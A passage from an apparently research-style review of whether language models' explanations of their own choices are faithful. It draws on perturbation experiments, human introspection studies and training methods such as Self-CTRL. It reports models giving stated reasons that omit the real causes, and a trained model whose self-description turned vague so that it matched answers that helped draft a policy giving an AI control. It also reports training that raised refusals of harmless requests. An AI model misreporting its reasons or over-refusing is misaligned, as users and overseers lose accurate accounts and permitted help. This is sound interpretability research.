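Matching patterns would score 1, but the averages in Parcalabescu and Frank's main results ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. They say this measure also tests self-consistency, though it comes closer to the model's workings. A low score isn't always a fault, because a model may need parts of the input to write a clear sentence even if it didn't need them to choose an apartment.

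Their argument is strongest about where an explanation came from. If the traveler only wants to know whether the model's choice depends on price, they can find out by changing the price, without looking inside the model. An explanation can also be accurate about a single run and still fail a self-consistency test, because an edit to the input can lead the model to use information it didn't use in the original run.

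### How strong the edit was

Raising the station's price from $90 to $91 should not change the recommendation, even if the recommendation was based on price. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) therefore grades edits from 0, for changes that don't affect the argument, to 3, for changes that clearly support a different answer. A language model assigned the grades, which correlated with a human annotator's at about 0.89.

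They applied the scale to reasoning traces from an earlier study, each with a deliberate mistake in one step. In one trace about wearing sandals in snow, the altered step describes snow as warm and sticky. More than half of the edits scored 0 or 1, and for most models fewer than 10 percent scored 3. A model that kept its answer after a weak edit may have looked inconsistent even though it was right to keep it.

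Le and colleagues want a model to change its answer after strong edits and keep it after negligible ones. They subtract the rate of changed answers for grade 0 from the rate for grade 3. These are the differences, in percentage points, on a set of science exam questions:

| Model | Edits to the trace | Edits to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.2 | 51.9 |
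| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.7 | 68.5 |

Llama 3 8B ranks last on edits to the trace and first on edits to the question. Le and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare models only on the same type of edit. They had few strong edits to traces, so the figures for those edits are less certain. Another problem is that even negligible edits to questions often changed more than 20 percent of answers.

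Pawar and colleagues found that the strength of an edit also affects whether a model's ranking of its reasons appears accurate. Replacing the top-ranked risk in a prompt with a very different one changed the model's rating about 71 percent of the time, while rewording the same risk changed it 31 percent of the time. Rewording the second- and third-ranked risks had about the same effect as rewording the first, so a researcher who only reworded risks might conclude that the ranking was unrelated to how much each risk affected the rating.

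### Whether a stated reason does any work

Pawar and colleagues ran two tests on the factors their models named. They changed one factor and checked whether the decision changed, to test whether the factor was necessary. They also kept that factor and removed or masked the others, to test whether it was sufficient for the same decision.

In the advisor task, the explanations were a much better guide to the models' general behavior than to individual decisions. How often models named a factor correlated at 0.903 with how often changing that factor changed the decision. But within a single response, the order of the three named factors correlated with their measured effects at only 0.349 on average.

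In 57.6 percent of the advisor responses, at least one unnamed factor was more necessary than the weakest of the three named. This comparison favors the unnamed factors because it compares the highest of 15 scores with the lowest of three, and each score is based on only three tries. With GPT-5.4, more reasoning improved the choice of factors as measured by sufficiency, and the share of responses that left out a stronger factor fell from 76 percent without reasoning to 40 percent at the highest setting. The order of the named factors did not improve as steadily.

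Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested reasons that cited missing information. Rastogi gave small open models a question and several short profiles, then had them choose a candidate, name one they had ruled out, and state what its profile lacked. Rastogi added the missing fact to that profile and asked again in a new conversation.

In one question, Llama 3.1 8B had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out another option, *The Hole in the Wall*, because that film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi filled this gap with a false sentence saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. An unrelated sentence of similar length had no such effect, and neither sentence changed the choice when Rastogi added it to a third film's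 profile.

Rastogi compared the effects of two sentences, one stating the missing fact and one unrelated, in about 380 cases from three models. In 25 cases, only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate, and in 7, only the unrelated sentence did. This ratio of 3.57 (95 percent confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26) was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In more than 90 percent of cases, however, the two sentences had the same result.

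The position of a sentence mattered even when its content was irrelevant. In a version with six candidates, an unrelated sentence switched the choice to the rejected candidate but not to a third one in 36 cases, and did the reverse in only 9. The rejected candidate may often have been the runner-up, so almost any change could get it chosen.

About 32 percent of the specific complaints were wrong because the model cited something as missing that was in the profile it had been given.

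The effect of the missing facts did not reappear clearly in a second group of three models, though that test was smaller. The added facts and the unrelated sentences also differed in fluency, and the effect was no longer significant in the one-third of cases where they were closest. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original choice. A date of death might influence a model's choice once it is added, even if the model did not originally reject the film for lacking one.

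### When different models agree

One model's explanation can also influence another model's answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed any explicit statement of the answer from one model's reasoning, then copied that reasoning into other models' traces. On medical calculations, this raised agreement among five models from a baseline of 25 percent to 66 percent.

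The models also converged on wrong answers when the reasoning led to them. Reasoning from the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 43 to 24 percent. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on the calculations. Other models that read its reasoning agreed with each other 39 percent of the time, up from 11 percent, but their accuracy stayed at about 30 percent.

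People may also find reasoning convincing when it leads different models to the same answer. In a survey of 15 researchers, ratings of the reasoning tracked agreement between models more closely than they tracked accuracy, though the survey compared only four sources of reasoning. Reasoning that leads other readers to the same answer works as an argument, but it may still omit whatever led the first model to that answer.

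Models can also name the same reasons without seeing each other's work. In Pawar and colleagues' advisor task, the four reasoning settings of GPT-5.4 scored 0.936 for agreement on the order of the factors they shared, but those orders correlated with the factors' necessity at only 0.19 to 0.45. Some agreement in the risk task was unavoidable, because two models that each name three of the four risks in a prompt must share at least two.

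Models may give the same reasons because they make decisions in similar ways or because they learned similar explanations. They train on much of the same public text, developers reward similar replies, and some models learn from the outputs of others. Counting each model separately can therefore overstate the amount of independent evidence. Rastogi's six models, for example, came from about three independent families.

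*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes a case in which models probably agreed because they shared a way of responding. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 rated how aversive they found their situation. After calling a tool named "reset_state", all four gave lower ratings, although their functional state had not changed. Opus 4.5's average fell from 4.00 to 2.55. The paper notes that all four are believed to have been trained using human feedback.

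If ten models have learned the same stock explanation, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the same as one model repeating itself. Disagreement can be more useful if researchers test it against the models' behavior. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Mayne and colleagues different reasons for the same prediction about an employee, each model's reasons correctly indicated how it would answer a changed version of the case.

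### Which kinds of agreement separate the readings

To distinguish between the three readings, researchers need a comparison on which the readings predict different results:

| Agreement | Rationalization | Reconstruction | Direct access to the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its reasons | Can produce it | Can produce it | Can produce it |
| Explanations follow the trace across runs with the same question and visible answer | Does not predict it | Does not predict it | Predicts it |
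| A model's explanation predicts its behavior better than another model's explanation does | Does not predict it | Predicts it | Predicts it if the trace contains the real reasons |
| Different models give the same reasons | Can produce it | Can produce it if the models have similar habits | Can produce it if their traces are similar |

Therefore, only agreement with the trace or with behavior can help choose between the readings, and only under the conditions in the table.

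The tests by Madsen and colleagues and by Rastogi do not compare the model with an outsider, but researchers could add a second model to propose the edit to the résumé or name what the rejected film's profile lacked. If the second model's suggestions changed the first model's decision as often as the first model's own suggestions did, the first model's explanations would have shown no special knowledge of itself. Even if the first model's own suggestions worked better, that would not establish direct access to its original reasoning, because in both tests the model decides again in a new conversation, where nothing from the original run remains.

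## What human self-explanation does and does not show about models

If a friend had recommended the apartment by the station and said price was her reason, the traveler would probably believe her, since she made the choice and ought to know why. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1970s, and researchers have adapted some of their experiments for language models. The findings about people are more mixed than the famous examples suggest, and some depend on human limits that models don't share.

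### The stockings and the observers

The best-known doubts about human self-explanation come from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality, and then asked why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

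In another of their studies, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pairs raised how often students gave target words such as "Tide" from 10 to 20 percent on average. The students could still recall the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or their mothers used it.

Many of these students may have been right. If 10 in every 100 would have given the target word anyway, the pairs made the difference for only about half of the 20 in every 100 who gave it after learning them, and nobody can tell which half. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. Nobody said so for some target words, but for one word the number who did was 2.44 times the estimated number affected. Students' reports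 that the pairs had affected them were therefore not much more trustworthy than their failure to mention the pairs.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked why they made a judgment, they answer by deciding which causes are plausible, using theories they share with others in their culture. If so, an observer who knows only the outline of the situation should do as well as the person who made the judgment. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application for a crisis center. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the application answered general questions, such as how much someone's good looks would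 affect their liking for her.

| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where the culture has clear ideas about what should count, but the observers were just as accurate. On the other three judgments, both groups made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Song, Lederman and colleagues' standard for introspection in models follows the same idea.

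The test is weaker than those correlations make it look. Each correlation compares averages for only five details. Each woman read only one version of the application, so the researchers could not measure what affected any one woman's judgment, and averaging would have hidden an unusual but accurate self-report. The observers' accuracy on intelligence, 0.98, also left the readers almost no room to do better. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that using the similarity between participants and observers as evidence confounds the test, and that participants may have been responding to hints about what the experimenters expected.

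Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual interpretation of the stocking experiment misidentifies what introspection is supposed to be about. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers might have held off on choosing the pairs they saw early. If the last pair then struck a shopper as sheerer, "It's sheerer" would accurately report what she noticed but leave out why she noticed it.

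### Split brains and swapped photographs

It is hard to rule out that people in the stocking study knew the cause and kept quiet. Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients avoids this problem, because the part of the brain that gave the explanation had no access to the cause. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibers connecting the two halves of these patients' brains. Each half saw only what was on the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half could speak.

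In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. P.S. explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had seen the claw and both choices, but not the snow scene.

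This is confabulation as *Stranger than Fiction* defines it: someone who lacks the answer gives one anyway, without meaning to deceive, when "I don't know" would have been correct. The case of P.S. shows that a person can explain an action fluently without access to its cause, but not how often people with intact brains do so. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes how researchers extrapolated from such patients to everyone else. The closest case among models is a model that must explain another model's answer after a switch has removed the reasoning. A model that still has its own reasoning is in a very different position.

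In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues led ordinary people to give false explanations for their choices. They showed each participant 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Many participants explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only that face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

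Hall, Johansson and a colleague later ran a similar study of moral opinions. People filled in a survey on a clipboard, and a concealed slip of paper reversed the meaning of some of the statements they had rated. Many then defended the opposite of what they had marked. According to Wu, people noticed 13 percent of the swaps at the time in the study of faces, and between 33 and 50 percent in the study of moral attitudes.

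How often people detect swaps varies with the material and with how researchers count detections. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people detected 34.4 percent of swaps between neutral faces but only 17.8 percent between sad ones. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10 percent of swaps when researchers counted detections at the time, and more than half when they counted retrospectively. The retrospective figure may include people who noticed but were too polite to object, as well as people who decided they had noticed only after a question suggested it.

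Someone who defends a swapped photograph must have invented at least some of her reasons, but she may still know why she made her other choices. Johansson and colleagues compared explanations of real and swapped choices and found them much alike in emotion, detail and certainty, which suggests that a listener would struggle to tell them apart. A confident tone is therefore poor evidence that a person is reporting her actual reasons.

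### When people's reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that psychologists had been asking people the wrong questions. In their theory, people can reliably report information they are attending to, or have just attended to and still hold in short-term memory. Thinking aloud while solving a puzzle only puts this information into words, whereas giving reasons may require information that the person never attended to and so has to infer.

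Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which a boy learned to use patterns to predict correctly whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. They pressed him, and he gave a wrong description. Ericsson and Simon think the answer had never been in his memory, so he had not misremembered it.

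Ericsson and Simon make a similar complaint about many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. In one, the experimenter told a participant that he had taken more electric shock than average and asked why he supposed that was. He could not have remembered the answer, because he had not compared himself with the average during the experiment. Experimenters in other studies asked people what they would have done under different conditions, or to summarize many trials at once. Some also left enough time for the relevant thoughts to fade. But Ericsson and Simon admit that they could only speculate about what the participants had attended to, because the studies had not measured it.

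Their own evidence comes largely from simpler tasks. In an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated a rule and then sorted a card, and in all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. In another experiment, the reasons people gave fitted where they had put the cards in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. The second result is weaker evidence, because a person who made up a reason afterward would also choose one that fitted. In the first experiment, people stated the rule before they acted, but this doesn't establish that they knew how they had arrived at the rule.

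Ericsson and Simon also suggest asking questions that call for specific answers. If researchers ask people whether they used subgoals to solve a problem, a "yes" is weak evidence, because people could say it without consulting any memory of the solution. It is stronger evidence if a person immediately names particular subgoals that fit the other evidence. Even then, the account can omit steps, especially those that have become automatic. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

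Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested one part of the theory in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did, with a correlation of −0.03, but describing or explaining their thoughts generally improved their performance. Explaining therefore involves extra thinking, which can produce considerations that would not otherwise have come up.

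This finding concerns people who explained while they worked. Someone who explains a choice afterward can't change it, but may still think of new considerations and mistake them for the original ones. The meta-analysis also doesn't establish that thinking aloud is complete or accurate, because a person could leave out most of what influenced her and still solve the puzzle just as well.

### Interviews and choice weights

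Better questions can also help people report on choices they have already made. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) used Johansson and colleagues' swap test, in which, the paper reports, people missed 79.6 percent of swaps. For some choices, an expert interviewer guided the participant in describing the choice. With this help, it found, people detected 80 percent of the swaps.

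Petitmengin and Lachaux (2013), in *Microcognitive science*, explain how such an interview works. The interviewer keeps the person to one occasion and shifts her attention from what she was thinking about to how it came to her. In their example, a woman with epilepsy remembers getting off her bicycle. Asked why, she says she knew she was about to have a seizure. The interviewer asks how she knew, and she describes a feeling of compression in her chest. After more questions about how the feeling began, she says it rose from her stomach to her head.

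A detailed answer of this kind could also be invented. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* reports that guided interviews often take more than half an hour to cover a single moment, and that people are very bad at them until they have had a lot of coaching. With so much coaching, it is hard to be sure that the interviewer is only helping people notice things and not suggesting them. The swap test provides a valuable outside check, but only on whether people know which face they chose. Dwelling on a choice could help someone remember the face without helping her know why she preferred it.

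Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, checked people's reasons more directly. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of movies. A table listed nine attributes for each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each attribute, and whether the person used a shortcut, such as deciding on one attribute alone. Participants then reported their own weights and methods.

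The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made a perfect correlation easy to achieve, but excluding people who relied on one attribute still left averages of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified their whole method, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

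Morris and colleagues also paid observers to work out another person's weights after seeing all of that person's choices. This is a harder standard than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose observers had only a general description. The people who made the choices still did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. They may have had an advantage besides introspection, such as memories of earlier choices or ideas about what they were like. The researchers found little sign of this but don't claim to have ruled it out.

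These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion about the stockings. The attributes were in plain view, and the researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose and made them wait seven seconds before answering. They also randomized the order of the two options. A person could therefore know exactly how much a home's size mattered to her and still have favored the home on the right without realizing it.

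The estimated weights also summarize 100 choices, so someone who reports them accurately knows how she tends to choose but may not know what decided the 37th choice. The same is true of the models that Plunkett and colleagues tested. The tasks given to models and people differed too much to rank one against the other.

### Contents and causes

Nisbett and Wilson thought people knew a great deal about the contents of their own minds, including what they were attending to, what they felt, what they planned and often the intermediate results of their thinking. But they thought people lacked access to the processes that turned one content into another. An acquaintance of theirs insisted that he knew how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's last name. That may have been true, but it did not explain how he had remembered his uncle's name.

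People can report their thoughts accurately and still miss what caused their behavior. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. People then usually thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea had come with images of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he probably had those images but doubt that the images were how he solved the problem.

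Ericsson and Simon criticize Nisbett and Wilson for leaving the distinction between content and process undefined. They also point out that the contents Nisbett and Wilson list are exactly those that Ericsson and Simon's own theory predicts people can report. The two sides therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since both expect people to be fairly good at reporting what they had in mind and worse at reporting influences they never noticed.

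"I considered the key desk" reports what a model thought about, while "I recommended the station because of the key desk" reports why it made the recommendation. If the model's notes have survived, anyone can check the first statement by reading them, but the second needs a counterfactual test. Still, a model could hardly have acted on the key-desk problem without representing it in some form, so the things it considered are possible causes of its recommendation.

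Choice blindness complicates this division in people. Nisbett and Wilson counted evaluations among the things people know about themselves, and a preference between two faces a few seconds earlier is surely an evaluation. Yet most people accepted the wrong photograph as the one they had chosen. Reports of contents are safer than reports of causes, but they still depend on memory, which a persuasive outside prompt can override.

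### Rebuilding the past

People usually recall an episode by rebuilding it from fragments, general knowledge and what they have heard since. Psychologists call this reconstructive memory. Philosophers disagree about when the result counts as remembering.

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher defended a causal theory of memory in "Remembering" (1966). They argued that to remember an event, a person must have experienced it, must now represent it with some accuracy, and must do so because of a trace the experience left in them. In one of their cases, a man has an accident, describes it to a friend, and then loses all memory of it. The friend later repeats the description to him. The man can now describe the accident accurately, and his own experience is among the causes of his description, but he is not remembering, because the information reached him through his friend.

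In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), Kourken Michaelian rejects the requirement for a trace. According to his simulation theory, remembering is a way of imagining one's past with a mental system that is reliably accurate. The material can come from anywhere, including other episodes and other people. An account can therefore be a memory even if nothing in it comes from the original experience.

Martin and Deutscher's theory corresponds closely to direct access, and Michaelian's to reconstruction. If a service deletes a model's notes, they can affect its later explanation only through the wording of the answer. The explanation would fail Martin and Deutscher's test but might pass something like Michaelian's, if the model's accounts of its reasons were usually right. General reliability is less useful to a traveler who wants to know why the model made one particular recommendation.

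A model that rereads its notes is more like a person reading a diary than a person remembering, and Martin and Deutscher would probably not call it memory. The difference hardly matters here, because a diary can be better evidence than a memory. The account's value as evidence depends on whether a different run would have led to a different account.

### What rationalizing is good for

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in "Rationalization Is Rational" (2020) that inventing reasons for an action afterward can be useful even when those reasons are not what caused it. People often act from instinct, habit or social norms. Evolution, experience or other people's practice has shaped these, so they can reflect useful information that the person has never put into words. When someone works out which beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopts them, they can use some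 of that information in deliberate reasoning.

Suppose a woman always avoids a certain street at night out of habit. Asked why, she decides that it is badly lit, and from then on she looks for well-lit streets in unfamiliar cities. Darkness may have had nothing to do with the original habit. Her new belief could still be a good one, though it could be bad if the habit was pointless or she guessed wrong about what makes it sensible. Cushman's argument gives people a reason to rationalize, but it does not give a listener a reason to treat the rationalization as a report of why the person originally acted.

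Research on swapped choices suggests that people adopt the reasons or preferences they are led to defend. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people start to like a rejected option more as soon as they accept it as their choice. An explanation can therefore misstate why someone made the original choice but come to describe their later preferences accurately.

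This could also happen to a model within a single conversation. Once the model has written that it chose the station apartment for its price, that explanation is part of the input for its next answer. If the traveler then asks for a place in another city, the model may give price more weight as a result. The traveler could take this as confirmation of the original explanation, even though the explanation caused the model to give price more weight. A new conversation would not include the explanation, and the model's weights would be unchanged.

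### The same swap for people and models

Wu's experiment comes closest to a direct comparison because it tested both people and models on pairs of AI replies. Wu recruited 50 people online and had each choose the better reply in 20 pairs. For four of these pairs, the page that asked for reasons showed the rejected reply, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants detected 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

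One question asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose a reply about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The next page showed the other reply, which mistakenly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and cited its claim about the planet's brightness.

Some people who did not object to a swap gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally chosen, even though a different one was in front of them. Something from the original choice apparently still influenced what they said, so their explanations were not wholly invented. Others probably noticed the swaps and said nothing, since nine people described the manipulation in the final questionnaire without having objected to any swap.

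Most of the models did far better while their reasons were still in the conversation. Without the reasons, four of the fifteen became clearly more likely to accept a false statement about their choice, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted one about half the time. One possible reading is that models share the human weakness and that their written reasons usually hide it.

The human and model tests were too different to compare directly. People saw one unlabeled reply and couldn't look back at the other, so they had to rely on memory. The models still had both replies and the letter of their choice in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 could have caught the error by checking that letter, so its failures can't be due to forgetting in the human sense. The other models could have succeeded the same way, so their success doesn't show that they remembered choosing.

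In a closer match, researchers would delete the model's choice and reasons, show it the rejected reply as the one it had picked, and ask what made that reply better. The model would then have no record of its decision. It could still object if it judged the replies again and preferred the other one, but it would be reconstructing its choice. People can do the same, so even noticing a swap doesn't prove that someone remembers the original choice. Researchers would learn more from pairs on which the model often changes its mind, because a new judgment would be a poor guide to the earlier one.

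Wu reports that models accepted more false statements when their original preference was weak. But Wu classed a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label for the pair. A model can disagree with a person and be sure of its choice, so the finding may reflect disagreement with people more than weakness of preference.

### Where the comparison fails

People cannot reread their thoughts, so much of the research on them concerns what survives in memory, how quickly it fades and what fills the gaps. A model may have a word-for-word copy of its notes, and if it then gives a different reason, forgetting can't explain the difference. When Hao and colleagues' models did not mention planted reasons that were still in the context, they were more like someone whose account differs from the diary open in front of them than like the shoppers with the stockings. The notes can still omit causes,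 as a person's diary can.

When a service deletes a model's notes, the loss also differs from human forgetting. People's memories fade unevenly and leave traces, which is why Wu's participants could be influenced by a choice they no longer seemed to recall. Petitmengin's interview methods have those traces to work with. After the notes are deleted, the model has only what survives in the remaining text, so no interviewer could help it recover the rest.

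Researchers can also rerun a model. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people, because a student who has named a detergent can't name one again without having learned the word pair "ocean-moon". A researcher can start a model from the same text a thousand times, with and without the cue, and measure how much the cue matters to that model on that question. Researchers can also reuse the same random draws, which comes closer to showing what a particular run would have done if the cue had been changed. They have more control still when they insert a known concept into a model's activations, because this sets the state that the model then has to report, which they can't do with human subjects.

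Because of these advantages, the human findings are more useful for suggesting experiments on models than for estimating how often models' explanations are right. Wu's participants missed 91 percent of swaps, but that figure can't be used to predict how often a model's explanation about an apartment will be wrong. Morris and colleagues' result is more encouraging, but it does not show that a model can accurately report how much weight it gives to price. Each rate depends on what information the person or model could consult, what the question asked for and how plausible the true cause was. Researchers can measure the rates for models directly.

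Models also learned to explain themselves from text that people wrote. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behavior by drawing on their culture's stock of plausible causes, and a model's training text contains much of that stock. A model may therefore praise the weave of a stocking, or apologize for a stereotype, because people do. Similarity between its explanations and ours is poor evidence that the same kind of process produced them, or that a model fails for the same reasons we do.

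An explanation can be better evidence of how an answer was reached when it comes from a person than when the same explanation comes from a model. Someone who says she added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 probably did, because she learned to describe the method while learning to use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same explanation but seems to have worked out the sum another way. It apparently learned to add separately from learning to describe addition.

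## Making later explanations track the original, and checking them

Developers could try to teach a model to answer and explain its answers together, so that the explanations match what caused the answers. Ordinary training rewards explanations that graders find convincing. To learn which reasons are true, a model needs a reward that depends on how it chooses, for example on whether it still picks the station apartment when both apartments cost $100.

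A model could earn even that reward in several ways. It could learn to consult what is left of the original run, or learn more about how it usually chooses. It could also change how it chooses to match its explanations, which would make them accurate about its next recommendation but not about the one the traveler already has.

Training can also produce accurate reports that don't depend on the thing reported. Tang and colleagues found this when small models estimated their own internal values from surrounding clues. In one version of the experiment, they switched off everything the model had learned in training while it read the text, then switched it back on for the report. The reports still matched the model's values on ordinary text, but when the researchers changed a value directly, the reports tracked the change no better than chance. The model apparently had to read the text differently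 before it could report on its own reading, so a model trained to explain itself differs somewhat from the one that gave the earlier answers.

### Rewarding agreement between words and behavior

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, reward a model when its description of its behavior agrees with what it does. The method has four steps:

1. In one conversation, the model describes how it handles a certain kind of request.
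2. In another, it responds to a request of that kind without seeing the description.
3. A formula or a language model scores how well the two agree.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more likely.

The researchers can let the training change the descriptions, the behavior or both. They call the first option explanation training and the second behavior training.

They first tried explanation training on imaginary coins, where a formula can score agreement exactly. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to write out flips for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. For half the coins, the model also learned to state that chance. For the other half it saw only flips, and it could imitate these coins without being able to state their chances. The researchers then had it state a chance of heads, p, for 40 of the flips-only coins, and scored each statement against flips the model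 had written itself:

score = [h ln p + t ln(1 − p)] ÷ (h + t)

Here h is the number of heads and t the number of tails. If the model writes 70 heads and 30 tails, stating 0.7 scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69, and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The model therefore scores highest by stating the proportion of heads it produces.

The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for statements no better than giving the average for every coin. On the 40 coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On ten coins left out of this training, it reached 0.64, about the same as for a model that had learned the true chances of all the other coins. So the model had learned something more general than the chances of 40 particular coins. But a coin's chance of heads describes only its overall tendency and doesn't explain any single flip.

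The second test concerned refusals. The model described in two or three sentences what it would and would not write for each of ten kinds of request, such as requests involving privacy. It then answered actual requests, and eight copies of the model judged whether the answers followed the descriptions. Each copy was told to favor or reject a particular moral theory, because Pres and colleagues hoped this would make the judges disagree when a description was vague.

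To check the result independently, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each description and write new requests that the model should refuse or accept according to that description. Before training, the model refused 36 percent of the requests it should have refused. After explanation training, it refused 92 percent and still accepted 99 percent of the others. After behavior training, the share of attacks on a standard safety test that got a harmful answer fell from 15 to 0.5 percent, but the model also refused 10 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent.

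Explanation training also made the descriptions more useful to Gemini for predicting the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, raising the normalized gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Behavior training lowered it to −0.29. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because after behavior training the model was easier to predict without a description, so a description could improve the predictions less.

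Some of the printed examples show how a description can become consistent with a model's answers without becoming informative. One user asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which products to prioritize. The model wrote the policy both before and after explanation training, but after training, its description of how it handles questions about human control over AI listed only things like instructions for hacking credit card systems and for suicide. All eight jurors found the answer consistent with this description, and it was, but only because the description no longer had anything to do with the request.

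The same change may partly explain the 92 percent. Gemini wrote the test requests for that figure from the descriptions, and most models will refuse to explain how to engineer a deadly virus. The gain on borderline requests is better evidence, since Gemini wrote those without seeing the descriptions.

In earlier attempts, the model often ended up claiming to follow the rule "be safe" in every situation, which may have been true but did not help predict its behavior. The researchers had less success with Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused anything in the training data. Vague and specific rules fit its behavior equally well, so the reward could not favor the specific ones.

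Neither kind of training gives the model access to an earlier run, because the description and the behavior come from separate conversations. Explanation training improves the model's account of its habits, and behavior training changes the habits to fit the account. Suppose the traveler's model describes its apartment choices as based on price, but they depend more on whether guests can collect the keys. Explanation training would teach it to mention the keys, while behavior training would push it toward the cheapest apartment, even if the traveler couldn't get into it.

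### Whether the model consults itself

Singh and colleagues point out that the models Plunkett and colleagues trained may have just memorized facts about their own preferences. Two 2026 studies offer evidence that some models do more than memorize.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer would change if they removed a cue, such as "Hint: A" in a multiple-choice question. They took the correct predictions from the model's behavior before training and never updated them, although training changed some of that behavior. When the old and new behavior differed, the model's explanations matched the new behavior 79 percent of the time on the hint questions and 63 percent on questions about refusals. A model that had memorized the training predictions would have kept describing the old behavior.

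The model also learned to predict its answers to nonsense questions that it had been trained to answer but never to explain. It predicted 90.5 percent of them correctly.

This worked only when the researchers also penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behavior better than the new. Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one question into another and compared the effect on the answer with the effect on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and at 0.527 in the one trained without it.

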